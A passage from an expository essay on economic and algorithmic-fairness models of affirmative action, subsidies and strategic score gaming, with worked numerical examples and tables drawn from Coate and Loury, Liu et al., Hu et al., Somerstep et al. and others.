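Below 13%, employers bring B's acceptance rate up to 84% by accepting two-thirds of its failures. An unqualified member of B now has a 73% chance of the job, so becoming qualified adds only 27 points, and in the next round only 27% of B do so. Employers notice, and have to accept even more failures to reach 84%. In general, if they believe that a share π of B is qualified, they accept (0.8 − π)/(1 − π) of the failures, and the share who become qualified in the next round is

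next π = 0.16/(1 − π)

The qualified share of group B falls from 40% to 27%, then 22%, and settles at 20%. At that point, employers hire three-quarters of the B applicants who fail the test. They hire 84% of each group and correctly believe that 80% of A and 20% of B are qualified. Coate and Loury call this a "patronising" equilibrium. In this example, it leaves B less qualified than before the rule.

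The formula has another solution at 80%, the equal outcome the rule was meant to produce, but it is unstable because small errors in employers' beliefs grow. If employers believe that 79% of B are qualified, they accept a few failures to make up the difference, and the qualified share falls to 76%, then 67%, then 49%, and on down to 20%. Small errors shrink around 20%, the patronising outcome. If employers think 25% are qualified, the next share is 21%, and if they think 15% are, it is 19%.

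If B is larger, at 20% of applicants, the same example ends with the two groups equally qualified. Employers at first accept all of B's unclear results and reject about three-fifths of A's. This gives members of B the full incentive of 0.8, while the incentive in A drops to 0.55. The groups overtake each other for several rounds, by less each time, until both settle at 80% qualified.

Acceptance rates could also be equal at 40% if employers come to accept only people who pass, whichever group they belong to. Coate and Loury warn that the policy could lower employers' opinion of A instead of raising their opinion of B, which would leave both groups worse off.

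In the model, the patronising outcome hurts employers and, despite its name, benefits the average member of B. The value of the job minus the cost of qualifying averages 0.08 for members of B before the rule, 0.52 if both groups reach 80%, and 0.82 under patronising, because most of them get the job without becoming qualified. Employers go from earning 0.16 on the average applicant from B to losing 2.36. This is possible because the model assumes that employers cannot refuse to deal with B or pay its members less, and that an unqualified person suffers nothing from doing the job badly.

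The gains also last only as long as the rule. If the regulator withdraws it, employers go back to accepting only passes, and B's acceptance rate drops at once from 84% to 8%. It then rises to 16% as people respond to the stricter standard. Coate and Loury were mainly interested in whether a temporary policy could produce permanent gains, and patronising clearly does not.

### When lower standards raise effort

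The rule can go wrong because two groups can have equal acceptance rates and very different base rates. In the table, an acceptance rate of 84% appears both when 80% of people are qualified and when 20% are. Coate and Loury prove that every equilibrium under the rule has the same base rate in both groups if a stricter standard always means a lower acceptance rate, after allowing for people's response to the standard. Roughly, this condition holds when the test is a weak indicator of who is qualified, or when becoming qualified is a poor investment for the average person even under the best incentives.

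Suppose the job is worth only 0.6, and a bad hire costs twice what a good hire earns. Without a rule, the qualified share is 48% in one equilibrium and 24% in the other. If B is a small minority, employers still have to accept some B applicants who fail the test to comply with the rule, about a third of them at first. But B's qualified share rises from 24% to 33%, 37% and 40%, and gradually approaches 48%. As it rises, employers need to accept fewer applicants who fail, and eventually none. Accepting those applicants still weakens the incentive to become qualified, but accepting applicants with unclear results strengthens it by more.

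The effect of a preference also depends on the starting standard. In the table, accepting unclear results as well as passes doubles the share who become qualified, but loosening the standard further reduces it. A preference can therefore encourage effort in a group that faces a very strict standard and discourage it in a group that already faces a lenient one.

This applies even if employers hold no self-confirming prejudice. Coate and Loury consider a group whose members find it harder to qualify, for instance because their schools were worse. If standards for both groups are on the lenient side, a modest push to narrow the gap in acceptance rates widens the gap in qualifications. If standards are on the strict side, the same push narrows both gaps. A regulator would therefore need to know which side of the peak employers' standards are on, and acceptance rates alone do not show this.

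It is hard to tell from theory alone how seriously to take the patronising outcome. In the three-result example, employers fill the quota by picking at random among people they know to be unqualified. Few real employers would do this. They would look for the best of those who failed, which would preserve some incentive to become qualified. But Coate and Loury show that the outcome can also arise when the test gives a continuous range of scores, again if group B is small enough.

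One laboratory test gives some reason for doubt. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) had people play the model as a game. The good outcome was easy to reproduce, but where the theory predicted patronising, participants invested more than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a "certainty effect", the tendency to put extra value on sure outcomes. That would fit the example above, where qualifying turns an 80% chance of the job into a certainty. A game cannot show how students and workers respond over years, so the effects of real programmes on effort are better evidence.

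### Designs meant to avoid patronising

A required acceptance rate can fail, but that does not make the original situation acceptable. *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action* (Foster and Vohra, 1992) models employers who choose whom to hire and workers who choose whether to train, with two classes of worker who differ only in their labels. It shows that an equilibrium in which employers discriminate is Pareto inferior to another without discrimination, so moving to the second would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Foster and Vohra base their case for affirmative action on this possible gain.

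The three-result example has the same property. If group B moves from 40% to 80% qualified, its members' average payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.52, employers' profit per B applicant rises from 0.16 to 0.64, and nothing changes for A. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to value equality. But it shows only that a better equilibrium exists, and a badly designed rule may not lead to it.

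Coate and Loury's result also depends on the two groups having no effect on each other. Fang and Moro point out that this holds in the model because wages are fixed and each worker's output is independent of everyone else's. They describe later work by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman in which firms compete on wages and need both skilled and unskilled labour. When more of group A become skilled, skilled work pays less and unskilled work pays more, so members of group B have less reason to train. Group A can therefore be worse off if more of group B become skilled. Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, find that an employment quota can fail in this setting too, leaving equilibria in which employers still treat the groups differently.

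Coate and Loury argue that rewarding workers directly for getting the job avoids the patronising problem, because it raises the incentive to qualify, whatever standard employers set. Other designs still target selection but change what employers must equalise or when they must do so.

Zhu (2024), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, proposes a different requirement, equal true positive rates across groups, which Hardt and colleagues called equality of opportunity. Coate and Loury rejected direct regulation of standards because nobody could check the estimates in an employer's mind. When a machine-learning model produces the estimates, a regulator can inspect them. Zhu proves that if the estimates are accurate, the requirement helps the worse-off group in every unfair equilibrium, and only fair equilibria survive in the long run.

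The three-result example shows why. Qualified people never fail the test, so accepting people who fail doesn't raise the true positive rate. Employers can comply only by treating unclear results the same way in both groups. If B makes up less than about 57% of applicants, employers do best by accepting all unclear results, and 80% of B then find it worth qualifying. If B is larger, employers do best by rejecting all unclear results, and the share of A that finds it worth qualifying falls to 40%. The groups are still equal, which is fair in Zhu's sense, but B doesn't benefit.

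The rule can fail if the model is biased, because employers would then equalise the wrong rates. Zhu therefore proposes a "common identity" rule, under which the decision-maker scores each applicant by averaging the model's estimates for someone with the same features in each group. Everyone with the same features gets the same score, and a feature such as a postcode cannot stand in for race. This rule still works when the estimates are biased, but the model must learn from data that record group membership. Zhu's proofs also assume, as Coate and Loury do, that the groups are alike to begin with.

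Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, restrict the preference to the start of a career. Workers first enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. They later move to a permanent market, where firms hire freely based on each worker's record.

Before entering, workers choose how much to invest in education, and firms can observe the amount. Investment costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, which Hu and Chen define as the share of all its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. They include this link because people from poorer communities have less access to educational resources. A firm that must hire, say, 30% of each group takes the 30% who invest the most, so its investment threshold is lower for group B. Once hired, workers choose whether to make an effort, which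 is easier for the qualified. The results go on their record. Firms in the permanent market keep only those whose record suggests consistent effort.

Patronising doesn't arise in Hu and Chen's model because nobody gets in without investing. Firms fill their quota from the top of each group, whereas employers in Coate and Loury's example fill it with people who failed the test. The permanent job also still depends on performance. This result depends partly on the assumption that firms can see exactly how much each applicant has invested.

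The groups converge because the temporary market admits equally able people from both, in proportion to each group's size. Group B's entrants are less often qualified, since they invested less, but the gap in performance is smaller than the gap in qualifications. If 84% of qualified and 60% of unqualified workers do well, a 20-point gap in qualifications becomes a 4.8-point gap in performance. Performance determines each group's reputation, which sets the cost of education for the next generation. If a 4.8-point gap in reputation produces at most a 4.8-point gap in qualifications, the next gap in performance is at most about 1.2 points. As the groups converge, firms have to adjust their hiring less and less to follow the rule, until they would meet it even if it were not required.

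Hu and Chen state that this always leads to a single, equal outcome. Their proof assumes that a gap in reputation never produces a larger gap in qualifications, but this does not follow from the assumption that a better reputation makes education cheaper. If a small improvement in reputation made education much cheaper, there could be several stable outcomes, and the groups could settle at different ones, as they do in Coate and Loury's model.

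Hu and Chen also compare the result with hiring that ignores group membership. Under that rule, group B's lower investment keeps many of its able members out of the temporary market, so its reputation never recovers. They prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the equal outcome is better for some people and worse for none. The members of group A who lose their temporary places would not have kept a job in the permanent market anyway, though this comparison leaves out what they would have earned in the temporary market. Hu and Chen also acknowledge that the path to the equal outcome, which takes generations, may not be fair by any standard.

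### Preferences at college and employers afterwards

In Hu and Chen's permanent market, firms judge workers by their records and ignore their group. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, ask whether a college's admissions policy can lead employers to do the same. In their model, each student has a fixed ability, which an entrance exam and college grades both measure with some error. The employer knows each graduate's group and grades, as well as the admissions rule for that group, and hires anyone whose expected ability is high enough.

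Suppose ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The errors in exam scores and grades also have a standard deviation of 10, and the employer wants applicants with an expected ability of at least 60.

| Group and exam score needed for admission | Share of the group admitted | Average ability of those admitted | Grade needed for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
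| A, 60 | 50% | 65.6 | 52 |
| B, 60 | 24% | 59.2 | 62 |
| B, 50 | 50% | 55.6 | 67 |
| B, 74 | 5% | 64.8 | 52 |

With the same exam threshold for everyone, graduates from B need a grade 10 points higher than graduates from A, because the employer allows for luck in scores. A score of 60 is more likely to be due to good luck if the person comes from a group that averages 50 than from one that averages 60.

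Lowering the threshold for B to 50 makes the employer's treatment more unequal. Admission is now weaker evidence of a graduate's ability, so the employer relies more on the group average and requires a grade of 67 from B's graduates. The college admits twice as many people from B, but the employer's requirement offsets this, and about 10% of the group gets the job under either threshold.

To make this employer treat graduates alike, the college would have to set a *higher* threshold for B, about 74, and admit only 5% of the group. In *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, Krishnamurthy and Edlin show that stereotypes about disadvantaged students can persist under admissions that ignore group membership when the stereotypes result from social inequality, though critics of affirmative action often blame them on lower admission standards. They also show that removing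 these stereotypes would likewise require a higher standard for disadvantaged students, which few people who want fairer admissions would accept.

Even the higher threshold works for only one employer. Another that wants an expected ability of 70 would require a grade of about 77 from graduates of group A and 79 from graduates of B. Kannan and colleagues prove that no pair of exam thresholds leads employers with a range of hiring standards to ignore group membership. Those employers would ignore it only if the whole distribution of ability among graduates were the same in both groups. Thresholds can't make it the same, because they hardly affect the most able people, who nearly all get in and who remain more common in one group than in the other. For similar reasons, no thresholds can guarantee that equally able people from different groups have the same chance of getting through college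 and into a job.

There are exceptions. If the exam measured ability perfectly, the college could admit only those who met the highest hiring standard, and employers would hire them all. A college can also withhold grades, as several top business schools do. In the example, if it admitted everyone who scored at least 63 on the exam and reported no grades, the employer would hire every graduate from both groups, because even B's graduates would have an average ability above 60. People of equal ability would then have equal chances. But the college would admit well over twice as large a share of A as of B, and the method works only for colleges so selective that admission alone is enough proof of ability.

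These results depend heavily on the assumption that college teaches nothing. A student admitted through a preference who learns as much as everyone else leaves with more ability than she would have had otherwise, and her employer has reason to take that into account. Kannan and colleagues say they leave out this learning, along with any effect of admissions policy on how hard people work before they apply. They also assume that the exam is unbiased. If it understates the ability of group B, the group B students who get in are more able than their scores indicate, and an employer who knew this would expect more of them.

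## Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified

In the three-result hiring example, employers' low opinion of group B is self-fulfilling and keeps the group at 40% qualified. A required acceptance rate is meant to break this cycle by changing how employers hire. A subsidy, such as free training, instead makes it cheaper for people to qualify.

Suppose a government pays 0.18 to each member of B who becomes qualified, and the job is worth 1. Qualifying raises a person's chance of getting the job by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 0.58, and 58% of the group qualify. Employers break even on accepting applicants with unclear results once 57% of a group are qualified, so they now do best to accept those applicants from B. Qualifying then raises a person's chance of getting the job by 80 percentage points, so the government can stop paying and 80% of the next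 cohort will still qualify.

Any subsidy above about 0.17 has this effect. A subsidy of 0.10 raises the share to only 50%, which is too low to change what employers do, and the share drops back to 40% when the money stops.

For every 1,000 members of B, the 0.18 subsidy costs about 104 per round until employers respond. More than two-thirds of that goes to the 400 people who would have qualified anyway. But in every later round, B's members are better off by 440 in total, and employers earn 480 more.

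This depends on employers noticing that the group has changed and revising their standard, which could take a while. Under the old standard they hire only people who pass, all of whom are qualified, so their recruits from B perform perfectly both before and after the subsidy. An employer who learns only from the people it hires would miss the change, which shows up only in the results of all applicants. The share of B who pass rises from 16% to 23%, and the share who fail falls from 48% to 34%.

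*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that do not know at first how to interpret minority applicants' characteristics and learn only from workers whom some firm has hired. If the early data happen to make the minority look worse, firms may stop hiring from it and never find out that they were wrong. Komiyama and Noda propose paying firms to hire people about whom they have little data, and ending the payments once firms have enough data to keep learning without them. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues in which the effects of affirmative action were short-lived if it ended before people's beliefs had changed.

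A subsidy would help here too. An employer who still believes that 40% of B are qualified expects to lose 0.67 on each applicant with an unclear result. If the government covered that expected loss on some trial hires, the employer would discover that it now roughly breaks even on them.

### Groups with different scores and different costs

The hiring example assumes that both groups have the same costs of becoming qualified and that the test works equally well for both. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops both assumptions. In its model, people and the institution take turns making their best response to each other. People become qualified if the better chance of acceptance under the current rule is worth the cost, as in Coate and Loury's model. The institution then chooses the rule that earns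 it the most, given how many people in each group are qualified. As before, an equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out.

In the paper's numerical example, acceptance is worth 0.6, and the costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Qualified members of group A score above 0.8 on a test and unqualified members score below it. In group B the cutoff is 0.4, so the test understates what B's members can do. Suppose also that the groups are equally large and that the institution gains as much from a qualified person as it loses on an unqualified one.

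| Threshold | Share of A qualified | Share of B qualified | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.57 for everyone | 43% | 43% | No |
| 0.4 for everyone | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B | 60% | 60% | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.8, the institution rejects two-thirds of B's qualified members, so few people in B find it worth qualifying. If the institution lowered the threshold to 0.4, it would accept another 133 qualified people for every 1,000 members of B, but also 200 unqualified people for every 1,000 members of A. It therefore leaves the threshold where it is. The equal outcome in the second row is unstable because, if slightly fewer members of B qualify, the institution raises the threshold, which discourages the rest from qualifying.

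Now suppose that qualifying costs members of B twice as much, perhaps because they borrow for tuition at high interest rates. The equilibrium that suited B disappears. Even with a threshold of 0.4, only 30% of B would qualify, too few to make up for the unqualified members of A who would also get in. The institution returns to a threshold of 0.8, where 60% of A and 10% of B are qualified. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove a similar result for tests with many features. If B's costs are high enough, the only equilibrium in which anyone qualifies is the one that suits A.

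A subsidy that covers half of B's costs doubles its qualified share to 20%. The threshold stays at 0.8, and A loses nothing. But the subsidy also makes a threshold of 0.4 an equilibrium again, and a larger subsidy can move the institution to it. If the subsidy covers more than two-thirds of B's costs, over 30% of B qualify even at a threshold of 0.8, and the institution does better by lowering the threshold to 0.4. B's qualified share then rises to at least 90%, while A's falls from 60% to 30%. A's share falls because half of its unqualified members now get in, so its members have less reason to qualify, even though their costs haven't risen.

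For a single group, Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that lowering the cost of qualifying always creates an equilibrium with a higher base rate, even if no rule can classify people perfectly. At the old equilibrium, the reward for qualifying is unchanged but the cost is lower, so more people want to qualify. If everyone were qualified, though, the institution would accept everybody and nobody would have a reason to qualify. As long as the reward changes smoothly with the base rate, there is a point in between where the share who want to qualify matches the share the institution expects. The proof doesn't show that the group will reach this equilibrium or stay there. Liu, Wilson and colleagues can guarantee an improvement only when the institution has a nearly perfect rule available, the subsidy is large enough and the starting base rate is not too extreme.

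### Subsidies and separate rules

Separate thresholds correct for a test that means different things in each group, but they don't remove differences in the cost of becoming qualified, which subsidies can. When costs are equal, the test is the only obstacle, and separate thresholds bring both groups to 60% qualified without any spending. If B's costs are twice as high, separate thresholds leave 60% of A and 30% of B qualified. A subsidy that covers half of B's costs closes the remaining gap, so the best policy in this example uses both.

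Separate rules can backfire when no rule classifies a group well. In the three-result example, employers apply a separate standard to each group, and the strict standard for group B keeps its qualified share at 40%. If the groups were equally large and employers had to use a single standard, they would see that 60% of all applicants were qualified and accept unclear results from everyone. B's qualified share would then rise to 80%. A temporary subsidy also raises it to 80% under separate standards.

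Liu, Wilson and colleagues ran simulations with more realistic scores, based on the credit scores of about 300,000 Americans in 2003, grouped by race. They assumed that people can pay for something, such as job preparation classes, that ensures they will repay a loan, and that people who don't will default. The scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap heavily in every group, so no threshold separates the two well.

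When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the qualified share among White and Asian people and lowered it among Black and Hispanic people, each by less than three percentage points. The effect could be much larger with other cost distributions, chosen to give one group several stable equilibria. From some starting points, separate rules then left a group far less qualified than a shared rule would have.

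The researchers next lowered the average cost of qualifying for Black people and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. This raised the final qualified share of the Black group under both shared and separate rules, though very large subsidies reduced the shares in other groups. Once the average cost fell below 0.35, the Black group's share fell too. At 0.30, with separate rules, it kept cycling up and down. A likely reason is that lenders relax their standards when most people are qualified, fewer people then bother to qualify, and lenders tighten them again.

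They warn against reading these simulations as policy advice. A capable business owner can still default because of an economic shock, so no amount of training makes repayment certain.

### When a subsidy leaves both groups worse off

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) reach a much bleaker conclusion about subsidies in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. In their model, people can pay to game their scores, but this never makes them more qualified, and it costs less for group A. The decision-maker knows what gaming costs each group but must publish one threshold for everyone. Its best threshold never wrongly rejects anyone from A or wrongly accepts anyone from B, so any mistakes favour A.

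To make fewer mistakes, the decision-maker can also offer to pay part of B's gaming costs. Hu and colleagues prove that in some cases this makes some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off.

In their main example, the groups are equally large and people's original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of A are qualified if their original score is at least 0.4, and members of B if it is at least 0.3. The cost of raising a score from x to y is

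group A: 8(√y − √x) + (y − x)

group B: 12(√y − √x)

Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody spends more than 1 to raise their score. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets the threshold at 0.398, which a member of B with an original score of 0.3 can reach by spending exactly 1. This threshold admits exactly the qualified members of B. But members of A can reach it from original scores as low as 0.272, so it also admits 128 unqualified people for every 1,000 members of A.

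A threshold of 0.546 would keep them out. Without a subsidy, however, it would also shut out 130 qualified people for every 1,000 members of B, which is slightly worse. If the decision-maker pays 44% of B's costs, the stricter threshold shuts out only 48, and the decision-maker comes out ahead even after counting the money. (It treats a payment of 1 as three-quarters as bad as a mistake.)

| | No subsidy | 44% subsidy |
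|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified people accepted, per 1,000 in A | 128 | 0 |
| Qualified people rejected, per 1,000 in B | 0 | 48 |
| Cost of acceptance, B member with original score 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cost of acceptance, B member with original score 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Cost of acceptance, A member with original score 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Decision-maker's loss, including the subsidy | 128 | 105 |

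Members of B pay only 56% of the cost of raising their scores, but they have to raise them much further. Everyone in B who has to game to reach the new threshold pays more than before, and some qualified people no longer get in. Members of A face the same threshold without any help, and only the decision-maker gains.

This proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Hu and colleagues also give examples with less unusual cost functions. In one, the decision-maker counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, yet its subsidy harms both groups even though it moves the threshold only from 0.550 to 0.552. If the subsidy is a flat sum instead of a percentage, some individuals can gain, but the average member of each group can still lose.

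### Buying qualifications and buying scores

The two sets of results are compatible because the subsidies have different effects. When a subsidy makes more of B qualified, an unclear test result becomes better evidence of ability, so employers have reason to accept it, but when a subsidy helps people game the assessment, a given score becomes weaker evidence and the decision-maker has reason to require a higher one. Liu, Wilson and colleagues draw the same distinction when they contrast a subsidy for tuition at a top high school with one for preparing for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

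It also matters who designs the subsidy. In Hu and colleagues' model, the decision-maker chooses the subsidy and the threshold together in its own interest. Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues (2023), in *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents*, consider an outside subsidy that gives every student more time or money to prepare for a school's entrance test. Scores in their model depend on both skill and effort, and some skilled students do badly because they have jobs or look after children. Extra preparation lets these students show their skill without increasing it, so the subsidy can help the school choose well and never makes its choices worse. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' model, where the decision-maker also gains, but it leaves open whether the students are better off.

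In practice, spending often improves both a person's skills and their score. Hu and colleagues treat SAT preparation as gaming, although they acknowledge that courses also teach some of the content. In the three-result example, suppose that a free course enrols 300 of the 600 unqualified people in every 1,000 members of B. If it teaches only the job, it has to make 172 of them qualified before employers will accept unclear results. If it also teaches test tricks that double the chance that someone who remains unqualified gets an unclear result, from 20% to 40%, it has to make 219 of them qualified. A course that teaches both can still work, but it has to make more people qualified to offset the effect of the tricks.

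People may also choose between improving their qualifications and gaming the algorithm. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that improvement costs more than gaming but tends to raise a score further. If improvement is very expensive, everyone who acts chooses gaming. If it is affordable, people further below the threshold improve, while those just below still game because they need only a few points. A subsidy for improvement could therefore lead many people to improve, but probably not those closest to the threshold.

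Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, study a subsidy that lowers the cost of improvement but not the cost of gaming. Anyone whom a lender or other institution has turned down is eligible. They prove that larger subsidies lead more people to improve. In simulations with data on law students, incomes and credit, gaming disappeared as the subsidy approached the full cost of improvement, and so did the gap between groups in how many people improved. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened that gap because they helped only people who could already nearly afford to improve, most of whom were in the better-off group. The results assume that the institution does not change its rule in response.

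Hu and colleagues suggest making that assumption true. A decision-maker that subsidises B can avoid harming it by classifying people the same way as before. If the threshold in their example stays at 0.398, a member of B with an original score of 0.35 pays 0.26 instead of 0.47, and nothing changes for A. But 68 unqualified people for every 1,000 members of B now get in, on top of the 128 from A. The decision-maker makes more mistakes than it did before and has to pay for the subsidy, so it would not choose this policy for its own benefit. Someone else would have to fund the subsidy or require the decision-maker to keep classifying people the same way.

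A fixed threshold has other drawbacks. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that, under certain conditions, a higher threshold leads more people to improve when improvement is affordable, and lowering the threshold for the worse-off group can lead fewer of its members to improve. In the three-result example, group B stays at 80% after the subsidy ends only because employers have relaxed their standard. A rule that froze the old standard would have sent the group back to 40%. When a subsidy pays for real qualifications, it would be better to stop the decision-maker from raising its standard but still allow it to lower the standard.

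## What equal base rates would and would not fix

If subsidies or selection rules completely closed the gap in base rates between groups, an imperfect model could in principle satisfy all the common fairness criteria at once. Somerstep and colleagues ask whether an institution can close that gap through its decision rule alone while still treating the groups equally.

In their account, an employer announces how it will score applicants, and people entering the labour market choose which skills to acquire in response. As older workers retire, these people come to make up the whole workforce. The paper applies two standards to this later population:

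- Equality of responses: the same share of each group is qualified.
- Equality of treatment: the groups have the same acceptance rate, the same false positive and false negative rates, and the same share of qualified people among those accepted and among those rejected.

The same rule has to equalise base rates and treat the groups equally. If the employer equalised base rates with one rule and then switched to another that treated the groups equally, people would respond to the second rule, and the base rates could diverge again.

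### Why one threshold per group is not enough

In the paper's first labour-market model, each worker has a single skill level, which determines how likely they are to be productive. The employer sees only an interview score, which is equally reliable for both groups, and sets a threshold for each group. Workers then improve their skills if the better chance of a job is worth the cost. Group B either starts out less skilled or faces a higher cost of improving.

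Because the interview works the same way for everyone, error rates are equal only if both groups face the same threshold. But the same threshold gives both groups the same incentive, and group B ends up less qualified.

The three-result hiring test shows the same conflict. Suppose the job is worth 1, and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 2 in group B. If employers hire everyone who passes or gets an unclear result, 80% of A and 40% of B qualify. Employers could lower A's rate to 40% to match B's by hiring only those members of A who pass, but they would then hire 40% of A's qualified members and all of B's. Somerstep and colleagues prove that in Coate and Loury's model, if B's costs are higher throughout, nobody qualifies under any rule that treats the groups equally.

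### How several skills make it possible

An employer can adjust error rates without changing incentives by scoring people on many traits, including some they cannot change, with a separate formula for each group. The weight on a fixed trait affects only who gets the job, whereas the weight on a skill that people can improve also affects what they work on.

Consider a small example that meets the paper's conditions. Applicants have four traits, each initially averaging zero in both groups. Two matter equally for productivity and two are irrelevant. People improve a skill by its weight divided by their cost of improving, which is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

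| Trait | Weight for A | Weight for B | Improvement in A | Improvement in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful skill, improvable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant skill, improvable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful trait, fixed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant trait, fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups improve the useful skill by 1, so they end up equally qualified. Their scores have the same average (2) and the same spread, and predict productivity equally well. Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration all hold, although the scores are far from perfect.

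In the example, however, the employer rewards members of A for a skill that does not raise productivity, and judges members of B partly on an irrelevant trait they cannot change. The first problem arises whenever the groups differ in their costs, because the conditions in the proof then make A's formula a worse guide than B's to which skills are worth improving. Two people with identical traits can also get different scores. For example, someone whose only strength is one point of the useful fixed trait scores 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The result equalises the groups' rates but not the treatment of similar individuals, although Somerstep and colleagues present it as reform without discrimination.

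They prove that many such rules exist when there are enough traits of both kinds, but that there may be none when there are too few. The proof covers groups that differ in either starting skills or costs. For groups that differ in both, they wrote an algorithm that repeatedly finds the employer's best rule and increases the penalty on any remaining gaps. In a simulation, the gaps nearly disappeared among the workers used to design the rule, but some remained among new workers.

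The employer also has to know how people will respond, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. If improving cost members of B three times as much as members of A, instead of twice as much, the formulas in the table would leave B about 6 percentage points behind in the share qualified and 7 points behind in acceptance rate.

### Changing what acceptance is worth

A simpler way to equalise base rates is to change what a favourable decision is worth. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, call this value the "stakes" of the decision. In the hiring example, employers could accept passes and unclear results from everyone but make the job worth 2 to members of B. Then 80% of each group would qualify, and the error rates would be equal too. But a member of B would get twice as much as a member of A for the same job.

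Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes can always reconcile equal error rates with equal reliability of acceptances, even when the test works better for one group. Equal stakes cannot do this if one group's costs of qualifying are higher throughout the distribution. In other cases they can, but the results vary widely. Suppose costs average 0 in one group, with a standard deviation of 2, and average 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. People with negative costs qualify without any reward, so the base rates start at 50% and 16%. A large enough reward, the same for everyone, brings both to 84%. If the second group's costs average −1 instead, the base rates start at 50% and 84%, and equal stakes can close the gap only by penalizing everyone who qualifies, which lowers both rates to 16%.

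A subsidy that covered half of B's costs would have the same effect on incentives as doubling the stakes, and everyone would get the same job on the same terms. Penn and Patty prefer to adjust stakes because institutions may be unable to see or change people's costs, but they often change fines, benefits and sentences.

### Why users may undo a fair model

So far we have assumed that the institution follows its own rule. In practice, a person often makes the final decision using the model's output, and may also know the applicant's group. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) shows that this person can have good reason to treat the groups differently even when the model's error rates are equal across groups.

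In the bank example from the start, the base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. When the model's error rates are equal across groups, 80% of the people it recommends in group A repay, compared with 63% in group B. Suppose a loan officer can offer a recommended applicant either a safe product that always earns 0.70 or a risky one that earns 1 if the applicant repays and nothing otherwise. The risky product earns 0.80 on average in group A and 0.63 in group B, so the officer earns the most by offering it only to group A. An officer who ignored group membership would earn less than they could on one group or the other. Morgan and Pass use a similar game in their proof, and the best group-blind strategy in that game is to choose between the two options by tossing a coin.

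Their theorem also covers approximate fairness. Suppose error rates are nearly equal and no user of the model, whatever their goal, could gain much by considering group membership. Then either base rates are nearly equal or the available data allow perfect prediction. But a particular user may have no reason to discriminate. For example, a loan officer who breaks even at a 60% repayment rate would lend to recommended applicants from both groups.

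This is a strong argument for narrowing the gap in base rates, since a regulator who corrects only the model may shift the unequal treatment to the next decision-maker. But we can conclude little from the theorem about what happens once the gap is gone. Morgan and Pass show that equal base rates allow a model that is fair in both senses, but their example is a model that gives every applicant the same output.

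### Equal base rates, unequal information

A useful model may still be unfair when base rates are equal, because its scores may be more informative about one group than the other. Suppose half of each group is qualified. In group A, half the members score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In group B, half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. The scores are calibrated, and the institution accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

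| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified people accepted | 450 | 300 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 50 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Base rates and acceptance rates are equal and the scores are calibrated, yet a qualified member of B is four times as likely to be rejected as a qualified member of A. The acceptance rates are also equal only because of where the threshold happens to be. With a threshold of 0.7, the institution would still accept half of A but nobody from B, and with a threshold of 0.3 it would accept everyone in B. Somerstep and colleagues avoid this problem in their first labour-market model by assuming that the interview is equally reliable for both groups.

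Unequal information about the groups can also make equal base rates diverge. For example, being qualified might raise a person's chance of acceptance by 80 percentage points in group A but only 20 in group B. If people decide whether to become qualified the way they do in Coate and Loury's model, members of B have a quarter of the incentive that members of A have, and B will probably fall behind even if its costs of qualifying are the same.

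The institution could equalise the error rates by randomly reversing three-eighths of its decisions about A, which would raise A's error rates to 40%. That would harm A without helping anyone in B. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) rejects this kind of solution and proposes "affirmative information", collecting more data about the group that the model serves badly. In the example, better data might split B's scores into 0.9 and 0.1 as well. The institution would still accept 500 people from B, but 450 of them would be qualified instead of 300.

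Affirmative action would instead lower B's threshold, say to 0.4. All 500 qualified members would get in, but so would all 500 unqualified ones. Affirmative information keeps the threshold the same and changes who clears it, so the institution gains too. The 150 unqualified members of B who used to get in by mistake lose out.

Reich developed the idea for groups with *different* base rates, where uncertainty does further damage. When data are limited, the best available estimate of a person's ability lies somewhere between their true ability and the average for people like them. In her model, the expected score of someone with true ability a is

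(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

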